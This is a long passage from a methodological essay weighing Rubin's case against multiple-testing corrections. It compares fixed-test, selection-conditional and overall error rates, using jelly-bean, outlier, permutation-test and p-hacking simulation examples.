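Rubin also accuses his opponents of the *fallacy of division*, the assumption that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. If there is a 0.098 chance that at least one of two tests will be significant, it doesn't follow that the second test has a 0.098 chance of being significant. *Redundant Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) makes the same charge against researchers who correct for a whole family of tests and then draw separate conclusions about each hypothesis.

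Rubin's analogy is a drug-testing programme in which officials test 20 athletes, look for a positive result and announce only that one. The search does not make the test less accurate for the athlete who failed it.

This is true, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks that testing more athletes makes each test worse. But the example is also persuasive because we assume that drug tests rarely accuse innocent people. If 20 clean athletes take a test with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one tests positive is 0.2 percent. At the 5 percent rate of an ordinary significance test, the chance is 64 percent. In a 2026 blog post, *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, Mayo again exempts the DNA search because its error rates are low. Her complaint about ordinary data dredging is that "a poor job has been done in the case at hand", whatever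 happens in the long run.

Rubin answers this kind of argument by saying that the relevant case is the individual hypothesis, and that the test of that hypothesis avoided error 95 percent of the time. However, 64 percent is also the selection-conditional error rate for the test of psychological problems in Mayo's hunt through 20 outcomes. Someone who uses that rate is still talking about one hypothesis and one test, but counting different samples, so they have not committed the fallacy of division.

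### What a hunted result tells a reader

Rubin and his critics often use a cartoon by Randall Munroe in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and announce a link with green ones. The example can show when a search weakens the evidence and when it does not.

Suppose the tests are independent, and each has a 5 percent chance of being significant if the colour tested is harmless and an 80 percent chance if it causes acne. The scientists publish one significant result, chosen at random if there are several, and nothing if there are none.

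| What is true | Chance of publishing a result about green | Chance of publishing a result about any colour |
|---|---|---|
| No colour causes acne | 3.2% | 64% |
| Only green causes acne | 51% | 92% |

A published result about green is 16 times as likely if green beans cause acne as if no colour does. A single planned test of green beans would give the same ratio, 80 percent to 5 percent. So Rubin is right for someone who already wanted to know about green beans in particular, because the search has not weakened the evidence.

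But most readers had no interest in green beans until they saw the paper. If they want to know whether any colour causes acne, they should consider how likely the scientists were to publish anything at all. That probability is 92 percent if one colour is harmful and 64 percent if none is, so the paper is hardly any evidence that one is.

The statistician Jelle Goeman made a related criticism in *Review of: "When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing"* (2022), before Rubin had worked out his current view. Goeman argued that Rubin had misunderstood the purpose of the familywise error rate, which is the probability that a study makes at least one false claim, whichever of its hypotheses are true. If purple and teal beans cause acne and the other 18 colours do not, uncorrected tests will produce at least one false claim 60 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent if all 20 are harmless.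 Controlling this rate at 5 percent guarantees that at least 95 percent of studies contain no false positives, which is useful even to researchers who never make a joint claim.

Goeman also found Rubin's rules illogical. They allow a researcher to claim without correction that teal beans cause acne, but require a correction to claim that at least one colour does. The second claim follows from the first, so it should not need stronger evidence.

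Rubin replies that Goeman confuses two ways of treating a hypothesis. A hypothesis about teal can be an interchangeable part of a joint hypothesis about all colours, or a distinct hypothesis. The error rate for the joint hypothesis does not measure the risk of error for the distinct one. Tailoring the error rate to each reported claim also gives researchers more statistical power.

This answers part of the objection. If the researcher cared only about teal and would have ignored a result for any other colour, they can infer that at least one colour causes acne and will be wrong no more than 5 percent of the time. The correction is needed only if they would have drawn the same conclusion from a result for mauve or purple. But then the error rate depends on what the researcher would have done with other results, which Rubin's approach was supposed to make irrelevant.

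Familywise control can justify claims about individual hypotheses, although Rubin suggests otherwise. If the chance of making any false claim is at most 5 percent, the chance of making a false claim about teal can't be higher than that. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, points out that the Bonferroni correction limits the error rate for each claim in this way, so researchers who use it can say which effects they found. The inference is valid, though the correction may be stricter than a particular claim requires.

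Another statistician, Sander Greenland, disagreed with Goeman and reviewed the same article favourably in 2022. Even Goeman allows that there could be a case for uncorrected tests if researchers present all their results side by side with equal emphasis. This is close to how Mayo and Cox treat the factorial experiment. The disagreement is sharpest over results that readers see only because they were significant.

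### Two tests of one question

The athletes are a poor analogy for the outlier example because each drug test concerns a different person, whereas the researcher tested one question twice. A closer comparison would be a laboratory that keeps retesting one athlete until a test comes back positive, then reports only that test. If each test of a clean athlete had an independent 5 percent chance of a false positive, up to 20 attempts would incriminate the athlete 64 percent of the time, even though the last test would be no less accurate than the others.

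Rubin agrees that the two self-esteem tests share a substantive hypothesis, that there is no gender difference in self-esteem. But he replies that their statistical null hypotheses differ, because the second test has a smaller sample and a procedure that excludes outliers. This reverses what he wrote in 2017, when tests with and without outliers were his standard example of testing the same hypothesis repeatedly.

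Some exclusions do change the question. If a researcher removes everyone who gave joke answers, the result might apply only to people who take questionnaires seriously, but the researcher should then say so. Someone who removes one extreme score and still concludes that men have higher self-esteem than women is still asking the same question. If a different sample size is enough to create a new hypothesis, a researcher who adds or removes a participant can never test the same hypothesis twice, unless they choose to describe the tests as a family.

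Hiding failed tests also weakens the evidence from the reported one when they all bear on the same question. Suppose a p-hacker has five independent ways to test for a gender difference and will report whichever one works. If there is no difference, they will still have something to report 22.6 percent of the time. Even if they were certain to succeed when there is a difference, a reported success would be only 4.4 times as likely with a real difference as without one. For a single planned test with 80 percent power, it would be 16 times as likely. The search in the jelly bean example left the evidence about green beans intact because the other tests concerned other colours, whereas all five tests here concern the same gender difference.

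Frane describes a similar case in medicine, where a company compares a drug with a placebo on five outcomes and success on any one of them could earn approval. Without a correction, an ineffective drug would pass about 23 percent of the time. Rubin would accept that error rate if the company claimed that the drug improved at least one of the five outcomes. But if the company reports only the successful outcome and makes an individual claim about it, the formal inference approach gives an error rate of 5 percent, although the regulator would still approve about 23 percent of ineffective drugs. The regulator makes the same decision in both cases, and that decision should not depend on how the company words its claim.

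### Statistical and theoretical errors

Rubin thinks p-hacking does harm by causing *theoretical errors*, which include mistakes about what a result means, how well the study measured something and whether the statistical model was suitable. A Type I error rate covers none of these, because it describes an imaginary situation where chance is the only source of error. He compares the error rate to the random error of a weighing scale, which stays the same even if the person on the scale lies about their weight.

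He also compares the reasoning to a logical argument. "All cats are gray, and this is a cat, so it is gray" is a valid argument even though most cats are not gray. Similarly, it can be true that a test would wrongly reject the null hypothesis 5 percent of the time if its assumptions held, even when they do not hold. Rubin accepts that the Texas marksman can therefore correctly calculate the probability of hitting his painted target by chance, although his claim to be a good shot is false.

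But a valid argument with a false premise gives us no reason to believe its conclusion. The reader of a p-hacked paper wants to know whether chance could easily have produced the evidence, and they can't learn that from a calculation whose result would be the same even if the paper were fraudulent.

One of Rubin's examples shows the difficulty of blaming theory. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn published a deliberately absurd demonstration that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes people younger. The difference in age was significant when they controlled for the age of each person's father (p = 0.040) but not otherwise (p = 0.33). Rubin suggests that the difference may be real but its interpretation misleading. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such differences "crud", meaning real effects of no theoretical interest.

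That is possible in a survey, where almost everything is slightly related to everything else. But if researchers assign people to songs at random, the song cannot affect when they were born, and any difference in age between the groups is due to chance. The statistical null hypothesis is then true, so rejecting it is a Type I error in the strictest sense. As Rubin says, a sensible reader would reject the conclusion on theoretical grounds, but that is because we already know that songs don't make people younger, and few hypotheses are so easy to dismiss.

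Rubin relies heavily on such readers. When scientists report that green jelly beans cause acne, he expects reviewers to ask why they tested only green ones. Whether hidden results matter then depends on what they would have shown. Nineteen precise tests that found no effect would count against the general claim that jelly beans cause acne. If the tests were weak, Rubin thinks readers could ignore them as an absence of evidence. A failed test of a different sweet would be irrelevant.

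This is a sensible account of how to interpret null results, but it gives critics little protection against someone who wants to mislead them. In an endnote, Rubin considers a researcher who leaves the beans' colour out of the report to avoid awkward questions, and says that the error rate is still valid. In his example, the p-value for green beans is 0.009. Adjusting for 20 colours would raise it to about 0.17, but a reader who doesn't know about the colours has no reason to adjust.

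Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, connects this reliance on criticism with Karl Popper. Popper measured the severity of a test by

p(e, hb) / p(e, b),

where e is the evidence, h is the hypothesis and b is background knowledge. The numerator is the probability of the evidence given both the hypothesis and the background knowledge, and the denominator is its probability given the background knowledge alone. A test is severe if the hypothesis makes the evidence much more likely than it would otherwise be. Unlike Mayo's measure, the formula does not mention how the researcher chose the hypothesis, and Rubin argues that private motives such as wanting a significant result have no place in it.

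But a search through 20 colours is an event in the study, not just a motive. Once readers know about the search, it is part of their background knowledge, and the probability that a significant colour will be announced is at least 0.64 even if jelly beans are harmless. Popper wanted evidence whose probability, given background knowledge, was well below a half. His formula therefore supports Rubin only if readers don't know about the search or ignore it.

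Rubin also concludes that p-hacking did not cause the *replication crisis*, the discovery that many published findings fail when other researchers repeat the studies. He argues that Type I error rates stay at their nominal level, so false positives can explain only as many failures as we should have expected. He blames theoretical errors, especially unrecognized differences between the original studies and the replications.

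The conclusion does not follow. Imagine 1,000 studies that each test 20 outcomes, with no real effects anywhere. About 1,000 of the 20,000 tests, or 5 percent, will be significant. About 640 studies will have at least one significant result, and if each publishes one, all the published findings will be false. Only about 5 percent of them will be significant again in an exact replication. Yet no test has an inflated error rate in Rubin's sense, and nobody has overlooked a difference between the original studies and the replications. Replication rates depend on the share of published findings that are false, and selective reporting can make that share very high while the Type I error rate stays at 5 percent.

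## How the error rate depends on the way the test was chosen

The researchers in that example picked their findings for being significant. Cox's coin toss also determined which test a researcher would run, but it did not raise the error rate. Taking logs of skewed scores is harder to classify, because the choice depends on the data but not on the test's result. A short calculation can show when a choice like this raises the error rate.

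### Three formulas

Let A stand for the test that the data lead the researcher to run, and let a stand for one particular test, such as the t test on logged scores. If the null hypotheses are true, the three error rates are:

- fixed-test rate: P(a rejects)
- selection-conditional rate: P(a rejects | A = a)
- overall rate: Σ P(A = a) × P(a rejects | A = a), with one term for each test that the data might select.

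The fixed-test rate includes samples in which the researcher would not have run test a, such as those with no skewness. Conditioning strictly on the choice of test, as Cox conditioned on the scale, means leaving those samples out. This gives the selection-conditional rate, which may differ from the nominal 5 percent.

Kuffner and Young (2018), in *Principled Statistical Inference in Data Science*, choose to control this rate, which they describe as the error rate of a test "given that it was actually performed". Their rate differs from the one Rubin's recent position gives, although the quoted phrase could easily be mistaken for a statement of that position.

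The definition of conditional probability connects the two rates:

P(a rejects | A = a) = P(a rejects) × P(A = a | a rejects) / P(A = a).

The fraction at the end is the probability that the researcher picks test a when it would reject, divided by the probability that they pick it overall. If the fraction is 1, the choice is independent of the result, and the selection-conditional rate equals the fixed-test rate. If the fraction is 2, the error rate doubles. With Cox's coin the fraction is 1, because the coin picks the imprecise scale half the time whether or not that scale would read high.

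*Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind* (Posch and Proschan, 2012) describes two ways a clinical trial can end up with more patients than planned. A trial planned for 100 patients may end with a few more because some were already enrolling when it reached its target. Nobody objects to this, and the usual test still has a 5 percent error rate because the final number of patients doesn't depend on the result. But if the researchers add patients because the result was almost significant, they give themselves a second chance to reject the null hypothesis, and the error rate goes up.

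### Choosing the larger of two results

Suppose a researcher measures two independent outcomes and converts each result to a z score, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 if there is no effect. The researcher tests only the outcome with the larger score, looking for a positive effect. Outcome 1 has the larger score, 1.96.

The fixed-test p-value is 0.025, the chance that one z score chosen in advance would be at least 1.96.

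For the selection-conditional p-value, we count only samples in which outcome 1 has the larger score. The chance that outcome 1 reaches 1.96 and also beats outcome 2 is

0.025 − 0.025²/2 = 0.0247.

The subtraction removes the rare samples in which both scores reach 1.96 and outcome 2 has the larger one. Outcome 1 has the larger score in half of all samples, so the p-value is 0.0247/0.5, or 0.049. It almost doubles because conditioning on this discards half of the samples but hardly any of those in which outcome 1's score reaches 1.96.

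The overall p-value is the chance that the larger of the two scores reaches 1.96, which is 1 − 0.975², or 0.049 again. At the nominal 5 percent level, the error rate is 9.75 percent, as it was for the researcher who tested whichever sex showed the larger effect. In the formula, the researcher picks outcome 1 in 50 percent of all samples but in 97.5 percent of the samples where outcome 1 is significant, so the error rate is 1.95 times the nominal rate.

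The selection-conditional and overall rates agree here because the two outcomes are interchangeable. They differ in the *file drawer effect*, an example that Kuffner and Young use. A researcher calculates many z scores and runs a two-sided test only on those above 1 or below −1. If there are no real effects, about 32 percent of the scores qualify, including all of the 5 percent that lie beyond ±1.96. The error rate among the tests the researcher runs is therefore 0.05/0.32, or about 16 percent, and reducing it to 5 percent would require a cutoff of 2.41. The overall rate, which counts every score whether tested or not, is still 5 percent because the researcher makes no claim about the untested scores.

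The error rate shows no problem when it is calculated over everything the researcher might have done, but it is three times the nominal rate when calculated only over the cases in which the test is run. The higher rate, 16 percent, applies to a reader who sees only the tests that the researcher ran.

The overall rate is a weighted average of the selection-conditional rates, so if each of those is at or below 5 percent, the overall rate is too. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, use a simulation to show that controlling the overall rate does not guarantee control of every conditional rate. One candidate has a real effect of four standard errors and the others have none. The researcher picks the candidate with the highest score and gives a 90 percent confidence interval for its effect, widened by a Bonferroni correction for the number of candidates. Overall,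 98.3 percent of these intervals contain the true effect, but only 81.1 percent do when the chosen candidate has no effect.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore prefer the conditional guarantee. If a government compares social programmes and adopts the one with the best result, the overall guarantee is weakest when that programme is the wrong one. They acknowledge that specialists disagree, and that some condition on selection only to control the overall rate.

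### Conditioning on the loser as well

The calculation for outcome 1 did not use the exact score of outcome 2. If that score was 1.5, a strict conditioner might argue that the imaginary repetitions should match it too, and so count only samples in which outcome 2 scored 1.5 and outcome 1 scored higher. If outcome 1 has no effect, it exceeds 1.5 in 6.7 percent of samples and reaches 1.96 in 2.5 percent, so the p-value is 0.025/0.067, or about 0.37.

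| Score of outcome 2 | P-value for a score of 1.96 on outcome 1 |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.37 |
| 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Ignored, apart from being lower | 0.049 |

García Rasines and Young (2025), in *Sampling models for selective inference*, describe the two methods as two ways of imagining the repetitions. We could redraw both scores until outcome 1 scores higher, or keep outcome 2 at its observed value and redraw only outcome 1 until it exceeds that value. If neither outcome has a real effect, either method gives a 5 percent error rate among the samples in which outcome 1 scores higher. Both methods take the choice of test as given, so that requirement is not a reason to prefer either.

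The figure of 0.049 assumes that outcome 2 has no real effect. If it has an effect of two standard errors, the researcher will choose to test outcome 1 only about 8 percent of the time, usually because outcome 1's score is unusually high. A nominal 5 percent test of outcome 1 would then reject a true null hypothesis in about 33 percent of the samples where the researcher ran it. Holding outcome 2 at its observed score avoids this problem, because the calculation then does not depend on outcome 2's true effect.

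Kuffner and Young make the same case with scores of 2.9 and 2.5. In their example, a researcher selects the score further from zero and tests whether its effect is positive. If we condition only on the selection and assume that the other effect is zero, the cutoff is 1.95 and the p-value for 2.9 is about 0.004. If we also condition on the other score being 2.5, the cutoff is 3.23 and the p-value is 0.15. Kuffner and Young recommend the stricter calculation, because if the other effect is really 2, the test with a cutoff of 1.95 has an error rate above 10 percent.

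García Rasines and Young also see a good case for conditioning on the losers' scores. They found that confidence intervals computed without this conditioning are 5 to 10 percent shorter, but take much more computing and are more sensitive to numerical approximations.

A defender of the conditional reading who accepts the strict version must therefore make another choice, much like the one between row and column in the two-by-two grid. Here, that choice determines whether a score of 2.9 counts as strong evidence or almost none.

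### A choice that leaves the error rate alone

Suppose a researcher compares the average scores of two groups, and the scores in each group follow normal distributions with the same spread. The researcher first subtracts each group's average from its members' scores and divides the results by the pooled within-group standard deviation. These standardized residuals show the shape of the data, including any skewness or outliers, but not the group averages or the spread. If the shape looks normal, the researcher runs the ordinary t test, and otherwise does something else.

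This choice does not affect the error rate of the t test, even though another sample might have led to another test. The t statistic depends only on the two sample averages and the estimate of the common standard deviation. Together these form a *complete sufficient statistic*, roughly a summary with all the information about the unknown averages and spread and nothing superfluous. Debabrata Basu proved that such a summary is independent of any statistic whose distribution does not depend on the unknown quantities, and the shape of the residuals is one such statistic. The t test would therefore reject a true null hypothesis at the same 5 percent rate among samples that look normal and among samples that look odd.

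Shamsudheen and Hennig (2023), in *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?*, credit a similar example to the econometrician Aris Spanos and use it to explain when a puzzle they call the *misspecification paradox* matters. A normal population occasionally produces a sample that looks non-normal. If researchers discard those samples, the remaining ones no longer follow a normal distribution exactly, so checking for normality makes the assumption of normality false. But if the t test would have rejected as often in the discarded samples as in the remaining ones, the paradox doesn't affect its error rate.

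Basu's theorem covers only the t test on normal data, and the procedure can still go wrong in other ways.

The other test may have the wrong error rate. Suppose a researcher switches to a rank test, which uses only the order of the scores, because the sample looks odd. The rank test is not a function of the averages and standard deviation, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a 5 percent error rate among the odd-looking samples, even if the rank test has that rate over all samples. The effect is often small. In Shamsudheen and Hennig's simulations with normal data, one procedure of this kind had an overall error rate of 5.12 percent.

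The other test may also have a different null hypothesis. If men and women have the same average self-esteem but women's scores are more spread out, the averages of their log scores will generally differ. A t test on logs would then reject more than 5 percent of the time, and those rejections are errors if the researcher's claim is about average self-esteem. This would happen even if the researcher had planned to take logs from the start.

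When data are not normal, a sample's shape can be related to its average. If a population has a long upper tail, for example, a sample that looks symmetrical has probably missed the tail, and its average will tend to be too low. The t test may then have a different error rate among samples that pass the check. In a comment on Mayo's work in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Christian Hennig agrees with her that checking assumptions is harmless if the check is independent of the main question. But he says that the vast majority of such checks are not exactly independent of it, so the effect needs investigating case by case. This dependence limits the theorem's practical value, because researchers check for normality when they suspect that the data may not be normal.

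Finally, many researchers would look at the skewness of all the scores together, without first subtracting the group averages. A few very high scores among the men could then produce both a long tail and a gap between men and women. Basu's theorem does not cover this case either, but another argument does, and it does not require normal data.

### Choosing the analysis without seeing the groups

Posch and Proschan consider clinical trials in which the researchers have to change the outcome or the analysis partway through. With some exceptions, the researchers can do this safely if they look only at the combined data, without knowing which patients received the treatment. The final analysis has to be a *permutation test*, which keeps the scores fixed and compares the observed difference between the groups with the differences that other assignments of patients to groups would give.

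To see why this works, suppose three men and three women fill in a self-esteem questionnaire. There are 20 ways to label three of the six people as men, and if men's and women's answers follow the same distribution, all 20 are equally likely given the answers. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis only if the true labels give men the largest advantage of the 20, so the probability of rejecting it when it is true is 1/20.

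Before finding out anyone's gender, the researcher notices that one item correlates poorly with the others and considers dropping it. Suppose one labelling gives the largest advantage with the item and a different one gives the largest advantage without it. If the researcher picks a version before learning the genders, the true labelling has a 1 in 20 chance of being the one that gives the largest advantage. But a researcher who already knows the genders can reject if the true labelling is either of those two, by picking the version in which it gives the largest advantage, and this doubles the chance of rejecting to 2 in 20.

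If the choice of test depends only on data without group labels, the permutation test has an error rate of at most 5 percent, whatever rule the researcher followed in choosing it. The researcher need not have written a rule down, or even have thought about what they would do with other answers. This partly solves the problem that nobody can know the whole rule, which Gelman and Loken write as φ(y).

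The self-esteem researcher ran a t test rather than a permutation test, but in large samples the two give almost the same p-value. Posch and Proschan describe a way to exploit the remaining difference. For some sets of scores, the t test would reject the null hypothesis under slightly more than 5 percent of the possible labellings, and for others under slightly fewer. A researcher could find out which without knowing the labels, then keep the t test if the figure is above 5 percent and switch to a permutation test if it is below. In a large trial the gain would be minuscule.

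A greater danger is that the combined data might reveal who was in which group. Posch and Proschan imagine an investigator who has data on deaths, serious illness and the amount of the experimental drug in each patient's blood. The drug levels show who received the treatment, so the investigator can pick whichever of the other two outcomes shows the larger effect. The permutation test is still valid, but only as a test of the hypothesis that the treatment affects none of the three measurements. That hypothesis is already known to be false, because the treatment puts the drug in patients' blood. In a study comparing men and women, data on height could reveal the groups in a similar way.

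In the simulations in *Adaptive clinical trial designs with blinded selection of binary composite endpoints*, choosing a trial's outcome from data without group labels kept the error rate under control, but choosing it with the labels inflated the error rate.

In Gelman's example of the joke answer, the researcher could have found the answer by reading every questionnaire, but noticed it only because the participant's scores contradicted the theory. The researcher had therefore already seen the relationship they were about to test, so the permutation argument doesn't apply.

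### Rubin's 33.66 percent

Rubin's 2017 figure of 33.66 percent for eight possible tests is 1 − 0.95⁸, the error rate for someone who runs all eight. The formula for the overall rate shows that a researcher who runs only one test would have an error rate this high only if the tests were independent and the researcher always chose a significant test when there was one.

| How the researcher picks one of eight independent tests | Overall error rate |
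|---|---|
| Always picks a significant one if there is one | 33.66% |
| Picks by a feature unrelated to the results | 5% |
| Picks a significant one only if all eight are significant | Less than one in a billion |

Rubin applied the figure to result-neutral rules, such as the skewness rule. If "neutral" means independent of the results, the middle row applies, and the number of possible tests does not affect the error rate. Applying the rule to new samples would lead to different tests, as Rubin said, but this does not raise the error rate if each test rejects 5 percent of the time in the samples where the researcher runs it.

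Real tests of this kind are also highly correlated. If every pair of test statistics had a correlation of 0.9, even someone who ran all eight one-sided tests and reported the smallest p-value would have an error rate of only about 11 percent.

One of the rules on Rubin's list of forking paths can lower the error rate. A researcher comparing self-esteem in men and women adjusts for age only if the two groups in the sample differ in age. Suppose age explains half of the variation in self-esteem but is unrelated to gender in the population. The adjusted test has a 5 percent error rate whatever the ages in the sample. The unadjusted test has a 5 percent rate over all samples, but the researcher uses it only when the two groups have similar ages. In those samples, age adds little to any gap in self-esteem between the groups, but the test's standard error still includes the variation due to age.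 If the average ages match exactly in a large sample, the unadjusted test rejects only about 0.6 percent of the time. The overall rate is therefore below 5 percent.

Correcting for forks that don't raise the error rate makes real effects harder to detect. For eight tests, the adjustment that Rubin recommended would lower the significance level to 0.05/8, or 0.00625. If the rule for choosing the test is neutral, the researcher's error rate is then about 0.6 percent rather than 5 percent. A one-sided test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect would have only about a 50 percent chance after the correction.

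Rubin also discussed a proposal by Nosek and colleagues to hide variable names from researchers while they decide about outliers and transformations. He thought this would prevent p-hacking but would not help with result-neutral rules, since the analysis would still vary from sample to sample. Posch and Proschan's argument shows that, for a permutation test, hiding the group labels is enough to keep the error rate at or below 5 percent, even though the analysis varies.

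In their regression example, Mayo and Cox would not adjust the p-value for a switch to logarithms that straightens the relationship. Whether they are right depends on how the researcher judges straightness. If the researcher looks for a curve in the residuals, the choice may have little to do with the significance of the slope. But many researchers compare the two versions by r², the share of variation that the line explains. In a regression with one explanatory variable and a fixed number of observations, a higher r² always means a smaller p-value for the slope. A researcher who picks the version with the higher r² has therefore picked the more significant one, and Mayo and Cox say that choosing by significance does require an adjustment. The researcher may not realize this, and could sincerely report choosing logs for a better fit.

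### Is the choice ancillary?

Cox conditioned on the coin because it is ancillary, meaning that the true effect does not influence it. This differs from the choice being independent of the test result under the null hypothesis. The table compares the two properties for tests with a nominal level of 5 percent.

| How the researcher chooses | Does the true effect influence the choice? | Selection-conditional rate | Overall rate |
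|---|---|---|---|
| A coin picks the scale | No | 5% | 5% |
| Shape of the residuals within groups, normal data, t test | No | 5% | 5%, if the other test also keeps to its level |
| Shape of the combined scores, permutation test | Yes | 5% | 5% |
| Tests the larger of two z scores | Yes | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| Tests a z score only if it is beyond ±1 | Yes | 16% | 5% |

A choice based on the combined scores can be harmless without being ancillary. If men have higher self-esteem and the sample contains far more women than men, the combined scores will have a longer upper tail, so a real difference makes the researcher more likely to take logs. That might affect the power of the test, but the Type I error rate concerns only the case where there is no difference.

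Conditioning on an ancillary statistic can also change a p-value greatly. It raised the p-value for Cox's single observation of 0.49 from 0.01 to 0.5. The coin is ancillary, which is a reason to condition on it, and also independent, which means that conditioning on it doesn't change the error rate. It is therefore a poor guide to choices that have only one of these properties or neither.

When a researcher tests whichever of two outcomes has the larger z score, the choice itself gives evidence about the effects. If outcome 1 has a real effect of one standard error and outcome 2 has none, outcome 1 is chosen 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if neither had an effect. Its selection is therefore evidence of an effect, and Cox's rule was to condition only on features of the data that give no such evidence. García Rasines and Young say that conditioning on selection necessarily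 means conditioning on something informative. They still consider it analogous to Cox's approach, because both condition on the random events that came before the researcher settled on a question.

Kuffner and Young go further and call conditioning on selection a modern version of Fisher's ideas. Statisticians already condition on some informative statistics, they note, such as the total number of successes when comparing two success rates. They admit that conditioning on the selection throws away information, but they accept the loss to control the error rate. Cox conditioned on the coin for a different reason, to make the imaginary repetitions relevant to the reading. The two aims can lead to similar calculations, but accepting Cox's argument about the coin does not commit anyone to conditioning on which z score was larger.

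Selection can make a coin toss informative. García Rasines and Young show this with a random sample size, and it also happens with Cox's scales. Suppose a researcher reports only significant readings. If the object has the correct weight, half of the reported readings will come from each scale. If it is 10 grams too heavy, the precise scale will almost always detect the excess and the imprecise one only 26 percent of the time, so about 79 percent of the reported readings will come from the precise scale. Which scale produced a reported reading is therefore evidence about the weight. García Rasines and Young find it counterintuitive to use such evidence when the researcher judged significance separately for each scale. They would condition on the coin first and then on the selection, which prevents the coin from counting as evidence.

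### What is left to dispute

When the choice of test is independent of the result, much of the dispute over forking paths disappears, including Rubin's 2017 argument that result-neutral rules are a serious threat.

When the choice of test depends on the result, people can agree on the mathematics and still disagree about what the p-value should describe. Outcome 1 has a 2.5 percent chance of reaching 1.96, and the larger of the two scores has a 4.9 percent chance. The test statistic is the score on outcome 1 in the first calculation and the larger score in the second. Both calculations use all possible samples, so neither involves conditioning. A reader who wanted to know about outcome 1 before the study began has some reason to use 0.025, but one who would have been equally impressed by outcome 2 should use 0.049.

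Cox's thought experiment can't settle this disagreement, because his coin has no bearing on the result. Someone who looks at two results, chooses the better one and reports 0.025 needs a separate argument to justify that figure, such as Rubin's claim that the error rate should depend only on the reported hypothesis.

In most real cases, readers also have to find out how the researcher made the choice. The permutation argument makes this easier, because the self-esteem researcher would only need to show that they decided to take logs before seeing the scores separated by gender, not what they would have done with every other sample.

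## What simulations show about tests chosen from the data

Few researchers hide the group labels or use permutation tests, and the tests they choose between are often correlated in ways that short formulas can't account for. Statisticians therefore simulate thousands of data sets in which the null hypothesis is true, apply a rule for choosing and reporting tests to each one, and count the false rejections. Rules that search for significance have very different false rejection rates from rules that check a test's assumptions.

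### Searching for significance

The best-known simulations come from Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*. They simulated an experiment with 20 participants in each condition and drew every score from the same normal distribution, so no condition had any effect. For each practice they studied, they generated 15,000 samples and counted those in which at least one of a set of analyses was significant at the 5 percent level.

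| Practice | Analyses | Samples with a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, with a correlation of 0.5 | A t test on each measure and one on their average | 9.5% |
| Adding participants | A t test with 20 per condition and another with 30 | 7.7% |
| Controlling for gender | A t test, and analyses that add gender or its interaction with the condition | 11.7% |
| Three conditions | A test of each pair and of the trend across all three | 12.6% |
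| The first two practices together | | 14.4% |
| The first three together | | 30.9% |
| All four together | | 60.7% |

Three independent tests would give 14.3 percent rather than 9.5 percent, so the correlation between the outcome measures clearly lowers the rate. Testing only the two measures would give about 9.1 percent, and also testing their average adds the rest.

The four separate rates add up to only 41.5 percent, so the rest of the combined 60.7 percent must come from analyses that use several practices at once, such as controlling for gender in a test of the second outcome on the larger sample. A few small choices can produce many analyses when a researcher combines them. A stricter threshold helps but doesn't solve the problem. At the 1 percent level, all four practices together still give a significant result 21.5 percent of the time.

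Simmons and colleagues also used all four practices in a real experiment, which seemed to show that a Beatles song makes people younger. Their first description mentioned 20 students and two songs, but they had tested 34 students with three songs and analyzed the data after about every ten participants. They had also collected ten other pieces of information, including the students' political orientation and their mothers' ages, so they could have used control variables other than father's age.

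Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated 12 kinds of p-hacking, with sample sizes from 30 to 300. The severity varied greatly.

| What the researcher tries | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Ten uncorrelated outcome measures | About 40% |
| Twelve methods of detecting outliers in a regression | Almost 30% |
| Logarithms, reciprocals and square roots in a regression | Up to more than 25% |
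| The whole sample, then each of two subgroups | Slightly above 10% |
| Four ways of treating a continuous predictor, such as splitting it at the median | About 10% |
| Seven tests of the same difference between two groups | About 7.5% |
| Rounding a p-value just under 0.051 down to 0.05 | 5.1% |

Larger samples did not lower the false positive rate when researchers searched through outcomes or subgroups. The rate depended on how many analyses they tried and how much those analyses differed. The seven tests in the table were an ordinary t test, a version that allows for unequal variances, a rank test and four versions that trim extreme scores. Seven independent tests would produce at least one false positive 30 percent of the time, but these usually agree because researchers run them on the same scores to answer the same question.

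In another simulation, the researcher tried several kinds of p-hacking one after another. Trying three methods of excluding outliers would have raised the error rate by 10 percentage points on its own, but it added only 3.5 points as the last step. Later steps added less because the researcher moved from one strategy to the next instead of trying every combination.

The rates for p-hacking are also upper limits for researchers who run only one of the same analyses. If the data are normal, as in this simulation, and a researcher chooses one of the seven tests by any rule, the overall error rate can't be much above 7.5 percent. Stefan and Schönbrodt expect a higher figure for non-normal data.

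### Did Simmons and colleagues measure the wrong rate?

Rubin accepts their arithmetic but denies that it is relevant. In the 2024 article, Rubin argues that 9.5 percent is the error rate for the joint null hypothesis that the experiment affects none of the three outcomes (the two measures and their average). The researcher in the example reports only one outcome and makes no claim about the joint hypothesis. The test of that outcome has an error rate of 5 percent. Simmons and colleagues said that undisclosed flexibility "allows presenting anything as significant". Rubin replies that it only allows researchers to present a vague and scientifically useless claim, such as that "the study's effect was significant".

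He is right about each separate test. In the simulation of two outcome measures, each of the three tests would have been significant in about 750 of the 15,000 samples. But those were not always the same samples, and about 1,425, or 9.5 percent, contained at least one significant result. A researcher with any of these samples could publish a false claim about an individual hypothesis without asserting a joint one.

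Rubin also complains that simulations calculate the error rate for a whole family of tests and then attribute it to each test. Simmons and colleagues did not make that mistake. They wrote that testing two outcomes almost doubles the chance of "a false-positive finding", and Rubin calls this conclusion correct.

The objection applies more strongly to some of their practices than to others. Their example of two outcomes is how much people like something and how much they would pay for it. A researcher could use either to argue that an advertisement made a product more attractive, so measuring both gives two chances to support the same conclusion. According to Stefan and Schönbrodt, p-hacking differs from inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results partly because the p-hacker changes the analysis but keeps the same general hypothesis. Adding participants also leaves the question unchanged.

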